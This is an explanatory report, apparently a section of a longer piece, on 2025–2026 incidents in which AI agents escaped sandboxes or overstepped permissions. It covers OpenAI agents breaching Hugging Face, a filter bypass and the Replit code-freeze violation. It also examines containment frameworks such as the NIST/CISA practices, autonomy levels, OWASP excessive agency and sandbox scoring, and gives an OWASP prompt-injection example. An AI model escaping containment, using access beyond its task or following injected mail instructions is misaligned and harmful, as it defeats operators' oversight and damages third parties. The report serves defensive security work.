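Both companies stopped some work while they repaired their containment. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion and of models derived from it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

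Anthropic announced its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted hacking evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents' probing of US government sites over the summer.

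A pause is disruptive because it removes access from every agent, including those doing nothing wrong, but it is the safest choice when a company does not know which other boundaries share the same weakness. In early July, OpenAI repaired one server and resumed testing within two days. The September response suggests that the company had become less willing to assume that a fault was isolated.

### Sorting the cases by cause

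| Incident | Boundary assumed to hold | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An instruction to change nothing | Too much access |
| PocketOS, May 2026 | Guardrails on destructive commands | Too much access |
| AISI, July 2026 | The intended scope of the task | Too much access |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Isolation from the internet | A misconfigured boundary, and a false statement to the model |
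| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Network controls and separation between agents | A boundary that failed |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | A network filter | A boundary that failed |

The labels simplify some cases. OpenAI's boundary failed partly because so many agents shared one server and one credential, which also gave them too much access. The file leak from Claude Cowork through an approved domain would also belong in the first group, but an outsider's instruction caused it.

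Each cause calls for a different remedy. Excess access needs a narrower permission, such as a database login that cannot delete. Testers can find a misconfiguration by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the test begins. A boundary that may have unknown flaws needs a second one behind it that does not share them. The remedy for a false statement is to tell the model which systems belong to the exercise and that everything else is real. This is easy to do, but a model may recognize the limit and continue anyway, as the Hugging Face agents did.

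In half of these cases, the agent caused harm without having to bypass any technical barrier. A stronger sandbox would not have protected Lemkin's records if the production login had still been inside it.

### Weak sandboxes or capable agents?

People who have studied the Hugging Face incident disagree about what it shows. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder blames the sandbox, arguing that many are poorly built and easy to leave, and that a properly configured one would have led to a very different result. He points to the single service that provided the approved route out of the sandbox, and to credentials that agents could reach and use. He also objects that OpenAI's early statements called the environment "highly isolated" without saying how it was isolated, so outsiders could not judge the claim.

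OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' capabilities. It accepts that existing controls needed strengthening, but stresses that the models found previously unknown flaws and combined them at machine speed. Its report concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". On this reading, a capable agent with enough time will find any remaining gap.

Coder and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in how the breach is explained. Coder provides environments in which companies run development tools and agents, so it benefits if customers believe that a better environment would have solved the problem. OpenAI benefits if readers attribute the breach more to the strength of its models than to its engineering. It also recommends wider use of AI for defence, a service it offers.

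The events of early July partly support OpenAI's interpretation. After OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses, agents found different ones within a day of the tests resuming, so fixing flaws one at a time could not keep up with the agents.

But Coder's chief executive has the better explanation of this breach. OpenAI had already seen agents misuse the same server in May and June, and it responded on 20 July by closing a route that it could have closed earlier. The Anthropic and AISI cases are also poor evidence that agents will find any gap, because those agents already had open internet access. For anyone designing a new test, though, OpenAI's assumption is safer because it leads them to add a second boundary even when the first appears sound.

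### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. ExecutiveGov reports that they draw on NIST's guidance for responding to security incidents and its experience testing frontier models. A NIST consortium group on agent containment also gave feedback.

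The first practice applies least privilege and egress control. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists its main measures:

- Operators should limit each agent's access to the information, systems and tools its task needs.
- They should use infrastructure once, where possible, and then discard it. Messages or credentials left by one agent would then not be there for the next.
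- They should restrict network access to a strict allowlist and send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway.
- They should pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or run a model without monitoring.

An allowlist alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's package server was an approved destination. Under the practices, operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to the National Law Review. Operators should therefore also monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, block agents' access to the logs, and place decoys, called canaries, that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.

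The recovery practice is most relevant to OpenAI's decision to resume on 7 July. Before restarting agents, an operator should confirm that the monitors, allowlists and shutdown controls work. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A replay of the June activity might have shown OpenAI that its repairs fixed particular flaws but left the route in place.

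### What counts as an SI control incident

The agencies define an SI control incident (SI is the government's term for AI) as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but must be intended to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one.

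"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The definition therefore excludes prompt injection and actions caused by a backdoor deliberately built into a model. If a stranger's bug report makes the failing-test agent push to the main branch, the agencies would treat the push as instructed. The push is uninstructed if the agent makes it on its own because the side branch returned an error.

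According to the National Law Review, an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the danger. Investigators of a prompt injection need to find the attacker and the injected text, but in a control incident they need to examine the model, check similar agents and ask whether training encouraged the behaviour. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may divide its wider guidance in a similar way, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

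The definition fits the Hugging Face incident well. The agents also followed messages from other agents in the same tests, but no adversary was behind those messages. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the operator had told the models to break into systems and had misinformed them about which systems they could reach. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction, so its action appears to meet the definition even though the practices were written mainly for training and evaluation.

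BeyondTrust objects that the exclusion is hard to apply. According to Lebanon 24's summary, the company argues that investigators seldom know an agent's intention when an incident begins. They do have an identity, its permissions and a record of actions, so it says they should first ask whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust sells products that manage identities and permissions, which gives it a reason to put them first. Its practical advice still holds, because revoking the credential and stopping the agent are sensible first steps whatever the cause.

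### The organizations on the receiving end

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, complains that the practices leave the victims of such incidents exposed. Mitiga helps companies investigate and respond to attacks, so it would gain customers if potential victims decided to make their own preparations. The agencies recommend notifying every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with that party's responders, so the complaint is too broad if it means that the agencies ignored third parties.

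However, all of this is voluntary and depends on the developer noticing first. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion itself, and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic's monitoring helped the organizations in its tests even less, since Anthropic found those breaches only by reviewing old runs.

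Eurasia Review proposes a standard record for incidents and near-misses that developers could share across borders. It would cover the agent's assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond them, how this was detected, the effect on third parties and the conditions for resuming. This would make cases easier to compare, but victims would learn nothing from the record until the developer had written it. A US Senate bill would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents, though The Vanguard USA notes that it would apply only to large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

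## Formal proposals for separating capability from authorized autonomy

Lemkin's code freeze was a limit on what Replit's agent was authorized to do, but no program enforced it. The US agencies' definition of a control incident also depends on such limits. Several researchers have tried to state them precisely enough for a program to check or an outsider to certify.

### Rights that leak and effects that travel

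The theory of access rights started with a discouraging result in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman described a computer's access rights as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists the rights the row has over the column. A fixed set of commands can change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give a colleague the right to read it, or by creating a new file. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right, such as the right to push to the main branch, into a cell that did not start with it.

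They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible system. Someone can write the commands so that the table imitates any computer program and the right leaks only if that program stops. No general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will stop. The proof depends on commands that can keep adding rows and columns without limit. If no command adds a row or column, the table has a finite number of states, and a computer could in principle check them all. Progent's solver avoids the problem by comparing two fixed policies instead of every possible sequence of changes. A company whose agents can start subagents, connect new tools and pass on credentials is closer to the unrestricted case.

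*Robust Composition*, Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, distinguishes "permission", which is direct access to something, from "authority", which covers the effects a program can cause, including through other programs. Suppose the failing-test agent has no permission to push to the main branch but can add labels, and a separate release agent merges any side branch labelled "ready". The failing-test agent then has authority over the main branch, although no access list shows this.

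The failing-test agent's authority also depends on how the release agent behaves. If the release agent merges a branch only after a person approves, the failing-test agent has less authority, even though both agents' permissions stay the same. An engineer can read a conventional program's code to learn how it will behave, but can only estimate what a language model will do.

### Five roles for the user

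In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its makers designed it to work without its user, and treat this as a design choice separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. For example, an agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has more autonomy but less agency than one that has many tools and keeps asking for feedback.

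Other scales connect autonomy with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Morris and colleagues, in which higher autonomy becomes possible as AI systems become more general. Feng and colleagues reply that a highly capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They name their five levels after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How they share the work | The failing test |
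|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The developer finds the fault and asks for a suggested line of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The developer writes the fix while the agent searches the logs |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice or preferences | The agent describes two possible fixes and asks which the developer prefers |
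| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential action | The agent writes the fix and asks before pushing it |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch or shut the agent down | The agent pushes the fix and leaves a log |

The failing-test agent has the same model, tools and key at levels 2 and 4, and is equally able to fix the test at both. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the developer edits it, and may decide to install the missing package themselves. The developer can also take over while the agent is partway through an edit. At level 4, the developer says in advance that pushes need approval, then hears nothing until the agent is ready to push or needs a login.

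The agent's permissions may also be the same at different levels. If the developer's key lets the agent push to the main branch at level 2, it does so at level 4 too, so the level alone doesn't protect the branch. If the harness blocks every push until the developer approves it, the limit holds whatever the model decides, which is the separation NIST asks for. If the model judges which actions are consequential enough to need approval, the limit is only as good as its judgment. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to keep approvers from agreeing to everything. Level 4 is much the same as level 5 when the developer approves every prompt.

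The scale also counts only the user's involvement, so a higher level does not always mean weaker oversight. It would place Claude Code's auto mode above manual approval because the user answers fewer prompts, but in Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

### Certifying a level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level of autonomy permitted for an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent will not exceed that level. An outside body would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could look up the certificate before working with the agent.

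A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, if a company gave the failing-test agent a tool for changing databases, it would have to renew the certificate, because the agent could now meet situations that require approval but that the original tests did not cover.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. If not, a user provides approvals, then advice, then more active help in later rounds until the agent succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

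This test seems to undo the separation the paper proposes, because it measures how much help an agent needs, which is largely a matter of capability. A strong agent whose makers told it to ask before every push might complete every task alone and be rated at level 5. The test also doesn't establish a maximum level. To certify the failing-test agent at level 4, an examiner has to know whether it would ever push without asking, and a record of successful tasks is weak evidence of that.

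An examiner could inspect a harness that blocks pushes and be fairly sure that it will keep blocking them. If the model itself decides whether to pause, the only evidence available for an autonomy case is test results. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy, and that an attacker can get past a check that works 99% of the time by finding the 1% of cases where it fails.

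The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the levels and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. The certificates are still a proposal. Feng and colleagues name the UK AI Security Institute and METR as possible issuers. They illustrate the levels with an imagined research task and report no trial of the certificates or the evaluation.

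### OWASP's three kinds of excess

OWASP, a security community known for its lists of common software flaws, offers a simpler division in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. The entry describes a weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever the reason for that output. It traces the weakness to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, often in combination.

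In OWASP's example, an assistant summarizes a person's incoming email, but its mail plugin can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. Any of three changes would stop this:

- The developer could choose a plugin that only reads mail, which removes the excess functionality.
- The assistant could log in with read-only access, which removes the excess permission.
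- The person could review each draft and press "send", which removes the excess autonomy.

The failing-test agent can have all three problems. It may have a general shell when a narrow `push` tool would do, a key that gives it access to every branch, and freedom to push without review. A developer could fix each problem without measuring the model's capability, because "functionality" here means what the tools offer.

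A model's capability still matters when a tool is open-ended, because a stronger model can do more with the same tool, such as a general shell. Azure SRE Agent, for example, improvised its own GitHub login. OWASP therefore advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where they can.

OWASP added a separate list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in December 2025. The project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to examine agents in more depth (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The list introduces "least agency", which the security vendor Aikido summarizes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP recommends it alongside least privilege for tools, approval of individual actions, sandboxes and egress controls. OWASP's "agency" is thus close to what Feng and colleagues call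 autonomy. The principle includes no scale for measuring autonomy, so each organization must decide the minimum an agent needs.

Excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models to third in the 2026 list. SC Media reports that the entry still covers functionality, permissions and autonomy. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but its announcement does not break them down by cause. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says excessive agency is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly. The ranking is evidence that practitioners recognize the problem, but it does not test whether the recommended controls work.

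### Least privilege at five levels

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani and colleagues, divides least privilege into five levels according to where a rule applies: tool inventory, invocation, argument, data and delegation. The table applies each level to the failing-test agent and lists a mechanism that could enforce it.

| Level | A rule for the failing-test agent | A mechanism that could enforce it |
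|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The agent has no tool for sending email | A filter that removes unneeded tools |
| Invocation | It may push only after the tests pass | Dogwood's history-dependent rules |
| Argument | It may push only to the branch "fix-test" | Progent |
| Data | It may not install a package whose name came from a stranger's bug report | Prompt Flow Integrity |
| Delegation | A subagent that reads the logs cannot push | Tokens that lose rights at each handover |

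Each level covers something the one above it misses. Removing the email tool doesn't protect the main branch, and a rule about branch names doesn't identify who suggested the package. A team can also use the levels to review an existing design. For example, a sandbox that treats all pushes alike has no rule at the argument level.

Progent cannot yet govern agents that click through web pages. For these agents, Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that checks the messages the browser sends to websites. A click on "delete" and a keyboard shortcut for deleting should both produce a message that a rule can recognize. ceLLMate requires website developers to describe what their sites' messages mean.

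Surapani and colleagues say that none of the underlying principles is new. They chose their sources from about 180 candidates and applied their requirements to three arrangements that organizations could deploy today. This supports using the levels to organize existing controls, but it doesn't show how much harm an organization would avoid by applying all five.

### Parisel's distance between two actions

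A company could apply all five levels to every agent and still overlook that its release agent merges whatever the failing-test agent labels "ready". In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) tries to measure what becomes possible when an agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence, whereas least privilege concerns what one agent can access.

The calculation begins with a tree of the company's organizational units. The whole company is at depth 0, its departments are at depth 1, their teams are at depth 2, and files and systems are at the ends of the branches. For two actions a and b on different resources, the distance is

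d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. If they are in different departments, that unit is the whole company, so D = 0 and the second factor is 1/2. If they are in different teams in the same department, D = 1 and the factor is 1/8. Each further level divides the factor by four. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

F is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2, based on labels that the company assigns. It is 1.00 for an ordinary resource, 1.75 for direct access to one where either secrecy or accuracy is critical, and 2.00 where both are. A resource also inherits the labels of the units above it, and the formula uses the higher of the two factors. F can at most double the result, so sensitivity never counts for more than a level of the tree.

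### A shared ticket queue

Parisel then draws an influence graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow from one agent to another marks a possible influence. An arrow requires the agents to have a meeting, meaning that the first can write to something the second can read, or that they can message each other directly. It also requires the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read to be at least a threshold, θ. For direct messages, Parisel compares all of both agents' actions and assumes that influence runs both ways, since a reply can also contain instructions.

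Suppose θ is 0.25, and Engineering and Finance are departments directly under the company. The failing-test agent writes tickets to a queue that belongs to Engineering, and a reporting agent reads them.

If the reporting agent also reads payroll records in Finance, the furthest pair of actions is writing in Engineering and reading payroll. D is 0, payroll has a factor of 1.75, and

d = 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875.

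This value is above 0.25, so Parisel's method draws an arrow from the failing-test agent to the reporting agent. Text from a stranger's bug report could pass through a ticket to an agent that reads salaries.

If the reporting agent instead reads only Engineering's resources, and the highest factor among them is 1.10, then D is 1 and

d = 1.10 × 1/8 = 0.1375.

This is below the threshold, so there is no arrow. The reporting agent still reads the tickets, and one could mislead it, but Parisel leaves ordinary least privilege to handle influence at such short range.

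With these settings, a simple rule could do nearly everything the formula does. Any two resources in different departments have a distance of at least 0.5, and two in the same department can reach 0.25 only if F is at its maximum of 2.00. The threshold therefore mostly tests whether two connected agents work across departments.

The result also depends on how the company draws its tree. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to a larger Operations division. Operations is then the smallest unit containing both an Engineering resource and payroll, so D is 1 and d = 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. A threshold of 0.25 would produce no arrow. A company that created such a division could lose the warning without changing any permissions. Parisel sets θ at 0.21875 to mark the boundary between Finance and Engineering, and treats the threshold as a policy choice that the company should document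 and justify.

### Reach, collusion and a separate budget

An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. In the payroll case, the failing-test agent's effective autonomy includes reading salaries. Effective autonomy resembles Miller's authority, but it is a worst case, because an arrow doesn't guarantee that the reporting agent would follow instructions in a ticket.

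Parisel also defines a collusion predicate, a test for dangerous combinations of agents. It does not require them to intend anything. Two agents, U and V, fail if any of these conditions holds:

- **Authorization composition:** U can approve something that gives V access, and U can influence V.
- **Decision manipulation:** U can approve V's access, and V can influence U. A coding agent that writes the evidence on which a release agent bases its approval would be an example.
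- **Cross-domain exposure:** U can influence V, and together they can reach two areas that the company has decided to keep apart.

A system satisfies least autonomy if no agents fail this test, every arrow is on a list of approved pairs, and no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions whose distance exceeds a separate budget. If the budget were 0.5, the failing-test agent would exceed it in the payroll case, where the distance is 0.875, even if the company had approved the arrow. An agent can also exceed the budget through its own permissions, without influencing any other agent.

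Parisel's paper is a single-author preprint, and its only evidence is an illustrative example with ten agents and 18 resources. Five of the possible connections count as meetings, and four of those become arrows. Two pairs of agents fail the collusion test although all four agents stay within their budgets. This result is the strongest argument for the theory, because a company that reviewed each agent's reach separately would find nothing wrong. However, Parisel designed the example to produce each kind of result, so it shows that the definitions work together but doesn't test whether the warnings would match real dangers.

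The measure misses some important dangers. Reading a database and deleting it are actions on the same resource, so the distance between them is zero, and the measure would not have flagged the excess access in the Replit case. Parisel acknowledges the problem and leaves the severity of operations to future work. The threshold also applies before the collusion test. If a coding agent misleads a release agent in its own team, the distance may be too short for an arrow, in which case the test won't detect the decision manipulation.

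The theory measures how far an agent's permissions extend through others. Despite its name, it does not measure autonomy in the sense Feng and colleagues use. Having a person approve every action of the failing-test agent, for example, doesn't change any distance. The list of approved pairs records what somebody has authorized.

The calculation is manageable, since 100 agents that can each take 50 actions give a computer at most about 25 million pairs of actions to compare. It can finish because the agents and permissions are fixed while it runs, which avoids the problem Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman identified. The company has to repeat the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval arrangements change, and an agent that creates subagents during a task may make the results outdated before anyone reads them.

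### Authority that depends on current evidence

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes a way to keep an agent's authorization current. An agent may be able to take an action and have access to the necessary system even though the evidence for trusting it with that action no longer applies. Under this proposal, whoever is responsible for the agent sets a ceiling on its authority. Within that ceiling, its authority at any given time depends on the organization's policy and on evidence that is still valid and fits the current conditions.

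Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested under certain assumptions about the market. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions without changing the agent's model or credentials. The system might then reduce the agent's trading limits, require human approval or restrict the agent to making recommendations. New evidence could later restore the agent's authority, but never above the ceiling.

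Each change in authority gets a new number, which Shajari calls an epoch. Suppose the system authorizes an order in epoch 41, and the agent's trading limit falls while the order is still in a queue, which starts epoch 42. The system then rejects the order at execution because its authorization is out of date. The same method could stop the failing-test agent's approved push if the company replaced the model before the push went through. Feng and colleagues' certificates would also need renewal after such a change, but they provide no way to stop an action already under way.

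Shajari also explains why companies have managed with loose permissions for people. Employees often have more access than they need, but supervision, professional duty and fear of the consequences discourage them from misusing it. An agent has no career or reputation to protect. A human contractor with the same login would probably have respected Lemkin's freeze.

The evidence comes from scenario tests of a trading agent with a simulated broker. In these tests, the software reduced and restored the agent's authority and rejected outdated actions. Shajari, an independent researcher, does not claim that the results carry over to other fields. The tests also do not settle how much evidence should justify a given level of authority, which someone still has to decide.

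### What each proposal requires in practice

| Proposal | What someone must measure | Who sets the limits | Reported use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy levels and certificates | When the agent involves its user | The developer, checked by an outside body | One risk framework adopts the levels | Imagined scenarios |
| OWASP's excessive agency | Which functions, permissions and unsupervised actions the task does not need | Whoever builds or deploys the agent | Published guidance for developers | Expert judgment and incident data |
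| Five levels of least privilege | What the task needs at each level | The operator and the user | Separate mechanisms cover parts of it | A literature review |
| Least autonomy | Every agent's actions, the resource tree, sensitivity labels and approval links | The company's security policy owner | None | One invented example |
| Evidence-based authority | How reliable the agent is, and under which conditions | Whoever is responsible for the agent, together with company policy | None | Tests with a simulated broker |

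The more formal proposals need information that companies often lack, and the intrusion at Hugging Face shows how that could make them fail. An influence graph would have linked OpenAI's agents only if someone had recorded that they could leave messages on the shared package server, but OpenAI believed the agents were isolated from one another. No list of permissions would have included the access the agents gained through unknown flaws.

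OWASP's three questions are easier to use because they don't require a threshold or a sensitivity factor. At PocketOS, someone could have asked whether the agent needed to delete a production database, whether its credential should allow that, and whether the deletion should happen without confirmation.

A company with dozens of agents has a harder task, because no single person is likely to know which agents read what the others write. It could use Parisel's graph without the distances. Engineers would record every place where one agent can write and another can read, and a named person would approve or remove each link. This would leave more links to review than a threshold does, but it would include the link between the failing-test agent and the release agent even if they belonged to the same team.

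## Whether agent permission engineering is becoming its own field

The person who keeps a company's record of every link between its agents has to understand sandboxes, tokens and policy languages, and also how a model behaves when a tool fails or a document contains instructions. Some people in the industry think this work needs new methods, while national cyber agencies treat it as part of ordinary computer security.

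### Seven tests for a field

The table lists seven tests for whether a body of work has become a field, with cloud identity management as a comparison. Specialists in that area decide which people and programs may use a company's cloud services.

| Test | What would count as passing | Cloud identity management |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed problem | Practitioners describe the same task | Deciding who and what may use each cloud resource |
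| Shared terms | A term means the same thing in different organizations | "Single sign-on", "access token" |
| Reusable methods | One team can copy another's design | Role-based access, temporary credentials |
| Common measures | Two assessors reach comparable results | The share of granted permissions that nobody uses |
| Standards | Products from different makers work together | OAuth 2.0 and SAML |
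| Venues and training | People meet, publish and study under the field's name | Identity conferences, courses and exams |
| Recognized jobs | Employers hire for the work by name | Identity and access management engineer |

Cloud identity management passes all seven tests and is still a branch of computer security. Its specialists apply familiar rules of authentication and least privilege to a newer kind of system. Agent permission work could likewise become a recognized specialty, but to become a separate discipline it would also have to involve problems that established security cannot handle.

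### An agreed problem

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the fullest official advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document sorts the risks of agents into privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents and tools connect) and accountability.

In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Thakker's rule would have blocked the deletion, because it limits an agent to actions that both the agent and the requester are permitted to take.

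OWASP's agentic top ten is based on attacks and failures. Sotiropoulos and colleagues link its entries to reported incidents, for example "agent goal hijack" to the EchoLeak data leak and "tool misuse" to a case involving Amazon's Q assistant. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) takes a management approach, listing five questions a company should be able to answer about each agent, including who it is, where it can go and what happens if it goes rogue.

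Despite starting from different points, the agencies and both industry groups want agents to have minimal access and people to keep control of consequential actions. The six agencies also insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, a question Feng and colleagues had left open. Agent permission engineering therefore comes close to passing the first test.

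The advice conflicts on what agents should be used for. The six agencies tell organizations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists autonomous response to security incidents among the uses for the most trusted agents.

### Terms that conflict

The six agencies call it "privilege compromise" whenever an agent gets more access than it needs, including through careless configuration. OWASP's nearest entry is "identity and privilege abuse", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as agents reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. If the failing-test agent holds an administrator's key but never uses it, the agencies' term applies, but OWASP's probably doesn't.

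Terms for autonomy conflict more. The Agentic Trust Framework has four levels with job titles:

- An Intern can only read and report.
- A Junior agent recommends actions and carries them out after a person approves each one.
- A Senior agent acts within set limits and tells people afterwards.
- A Principal agent works on its own within an approved domain and passes unusual cases to a person.

The alliance matches these levels of "autonomy" to four scopes of "agency" that AWS defined in November 2025. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency.

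Five days before the alliance published this scheme, its chief executive proposed another in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026). It has six levels, numbered 0 to 5 like those for self-driving cars. Reavis called it an invitation to a conversation and said he was unsure whether it was worth developing. The same level number now means different things in different schemes.

| Scheme | Meaning of level 2 | The failing-test agent at level 2 |
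|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user and the agent plan and work together | The developer writes the fix while the agent searches the logs |
| Agentic Trust Framework | A person approves every action | The developer approves each edit, installation and push |
| Reavis | A person approves a plan, and the agent carries it out | The developer approves the whole plan once |

Agent permission work does not yet have the shared terms expected of a separate field. A supplier that advertises a "level 2 agent" could mean any of several things, because definitions of the levels differ. The Cloud Security Alliance has since built on the version that uses job titles in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which it released in June for open peer review.

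### How an agent earns a promotion

To move up the job-title ladder, an agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so reaching Principal takes at least 14 weeks. Each promotion has five gates covering performance, security checks, business value, incident history and sign-off by named roles. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent.

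This gives companies a procedure, which most autonomy scales lack, but meeting some of the thresholds is weak evidence of safety. An agent can leave the Junior level only if people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. Anthropic's experiment with testers showed that people may approve even dangerous requests, so an agent could earn promotion because its reviewers had stopped reading its recommendations. The alliance lists approval fatigue as a risk at the Junior level but still uses approvals as evidence for promotion.

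The incident gate requires a Senior agent to avoid critical incidents for eight weeks. If the agent takes 1,000 independent actions in that time and each has a 0.3% chance of causing a critical incident, the chance of a clean record is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A clean record therefore rules out high incident rates, but not lower rates that would still matter to a company running many agents.

The ladder also doesn't require adversarial testing until promotion to Principal. A Senior agent already acts without prior approval, and the alliance suggests letting one process customer refunds. An agent with that much freedom should undergo prompt-injection tests before it starts, because customers can send it messages.

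### A scale for comparing sandboxes

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, proposes a scoring scheme for comparing products, which is a more technical candidate for a common measure. georgebuilds complains that "sandboxed" can describe anything from a virtual machine to a folder mounted as read-only. The scheme dates from March 2026, according to TechRadar.

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, action governance (control over which operations the agent performs) and observability (what the logs record). Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. The project's scoring document defines the scores as shown below.

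| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces a limit | A command with the user's full rights |
| 1 | The program can get around the limit | Proxy settings in environment variables, as in OpenAI's first Windows prototype |
| 2 | A separate program enforces the limit, and an operator can change it | A policy engine |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Apple's Seatbelt |
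| 4 | The thing to protect is not inside the sandbox at all | A credential proxy outside the sandbox |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust the control. An on-off switch scores 1, a list of allowed destinations scores 2, and a rule that inspects the content of each request scores 3.

E2B's rented sandboxes, for example, run in Firecracker microVMs, so their compute isolation scores 4 for strength. It scores 1 for fineness because it is either on or off, and georgebuilds writes the pair as 4.1. E2B's credentials layer scores only 1.1 because secrets sit in environment variables that the agent can read. Another assessor might give that layer a 0, because the project's own reference table gives that score to an agent that can see every credential.

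Fixed rules then turn the strength scores into a judgment about each of seven threats. A product fully addresses data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. E2B scores 4, 2 and 1 on those layers, so its protection is partial. An assessor scores two products together by taking the higher strength score at each layer. Warden, a policy tool, scores 2 for credentials, so it and E2B together fully address data theft.

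These rules would probably have missed the Claude Cowork leak. Cowork limited files, hosts and credentials, so all three layers would probably have scored 2 or more. Files could still leave through an approved host. Anthropic's fix, a more precise network rule, would raise the fineness score, but the threat rules depend only on strength.

The published scores also reflect what a product can do when configured well. Claude Code gets a 3 for compute isolation, although its sandbox is off until the user turns it on. By default, Claude can also request to run a blocked command outside the sandbox, which should cap the layer's score at 1 under the project's rules. A buyer who reads only the score could overestimate the protection most users have.

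### How widely people use the scale

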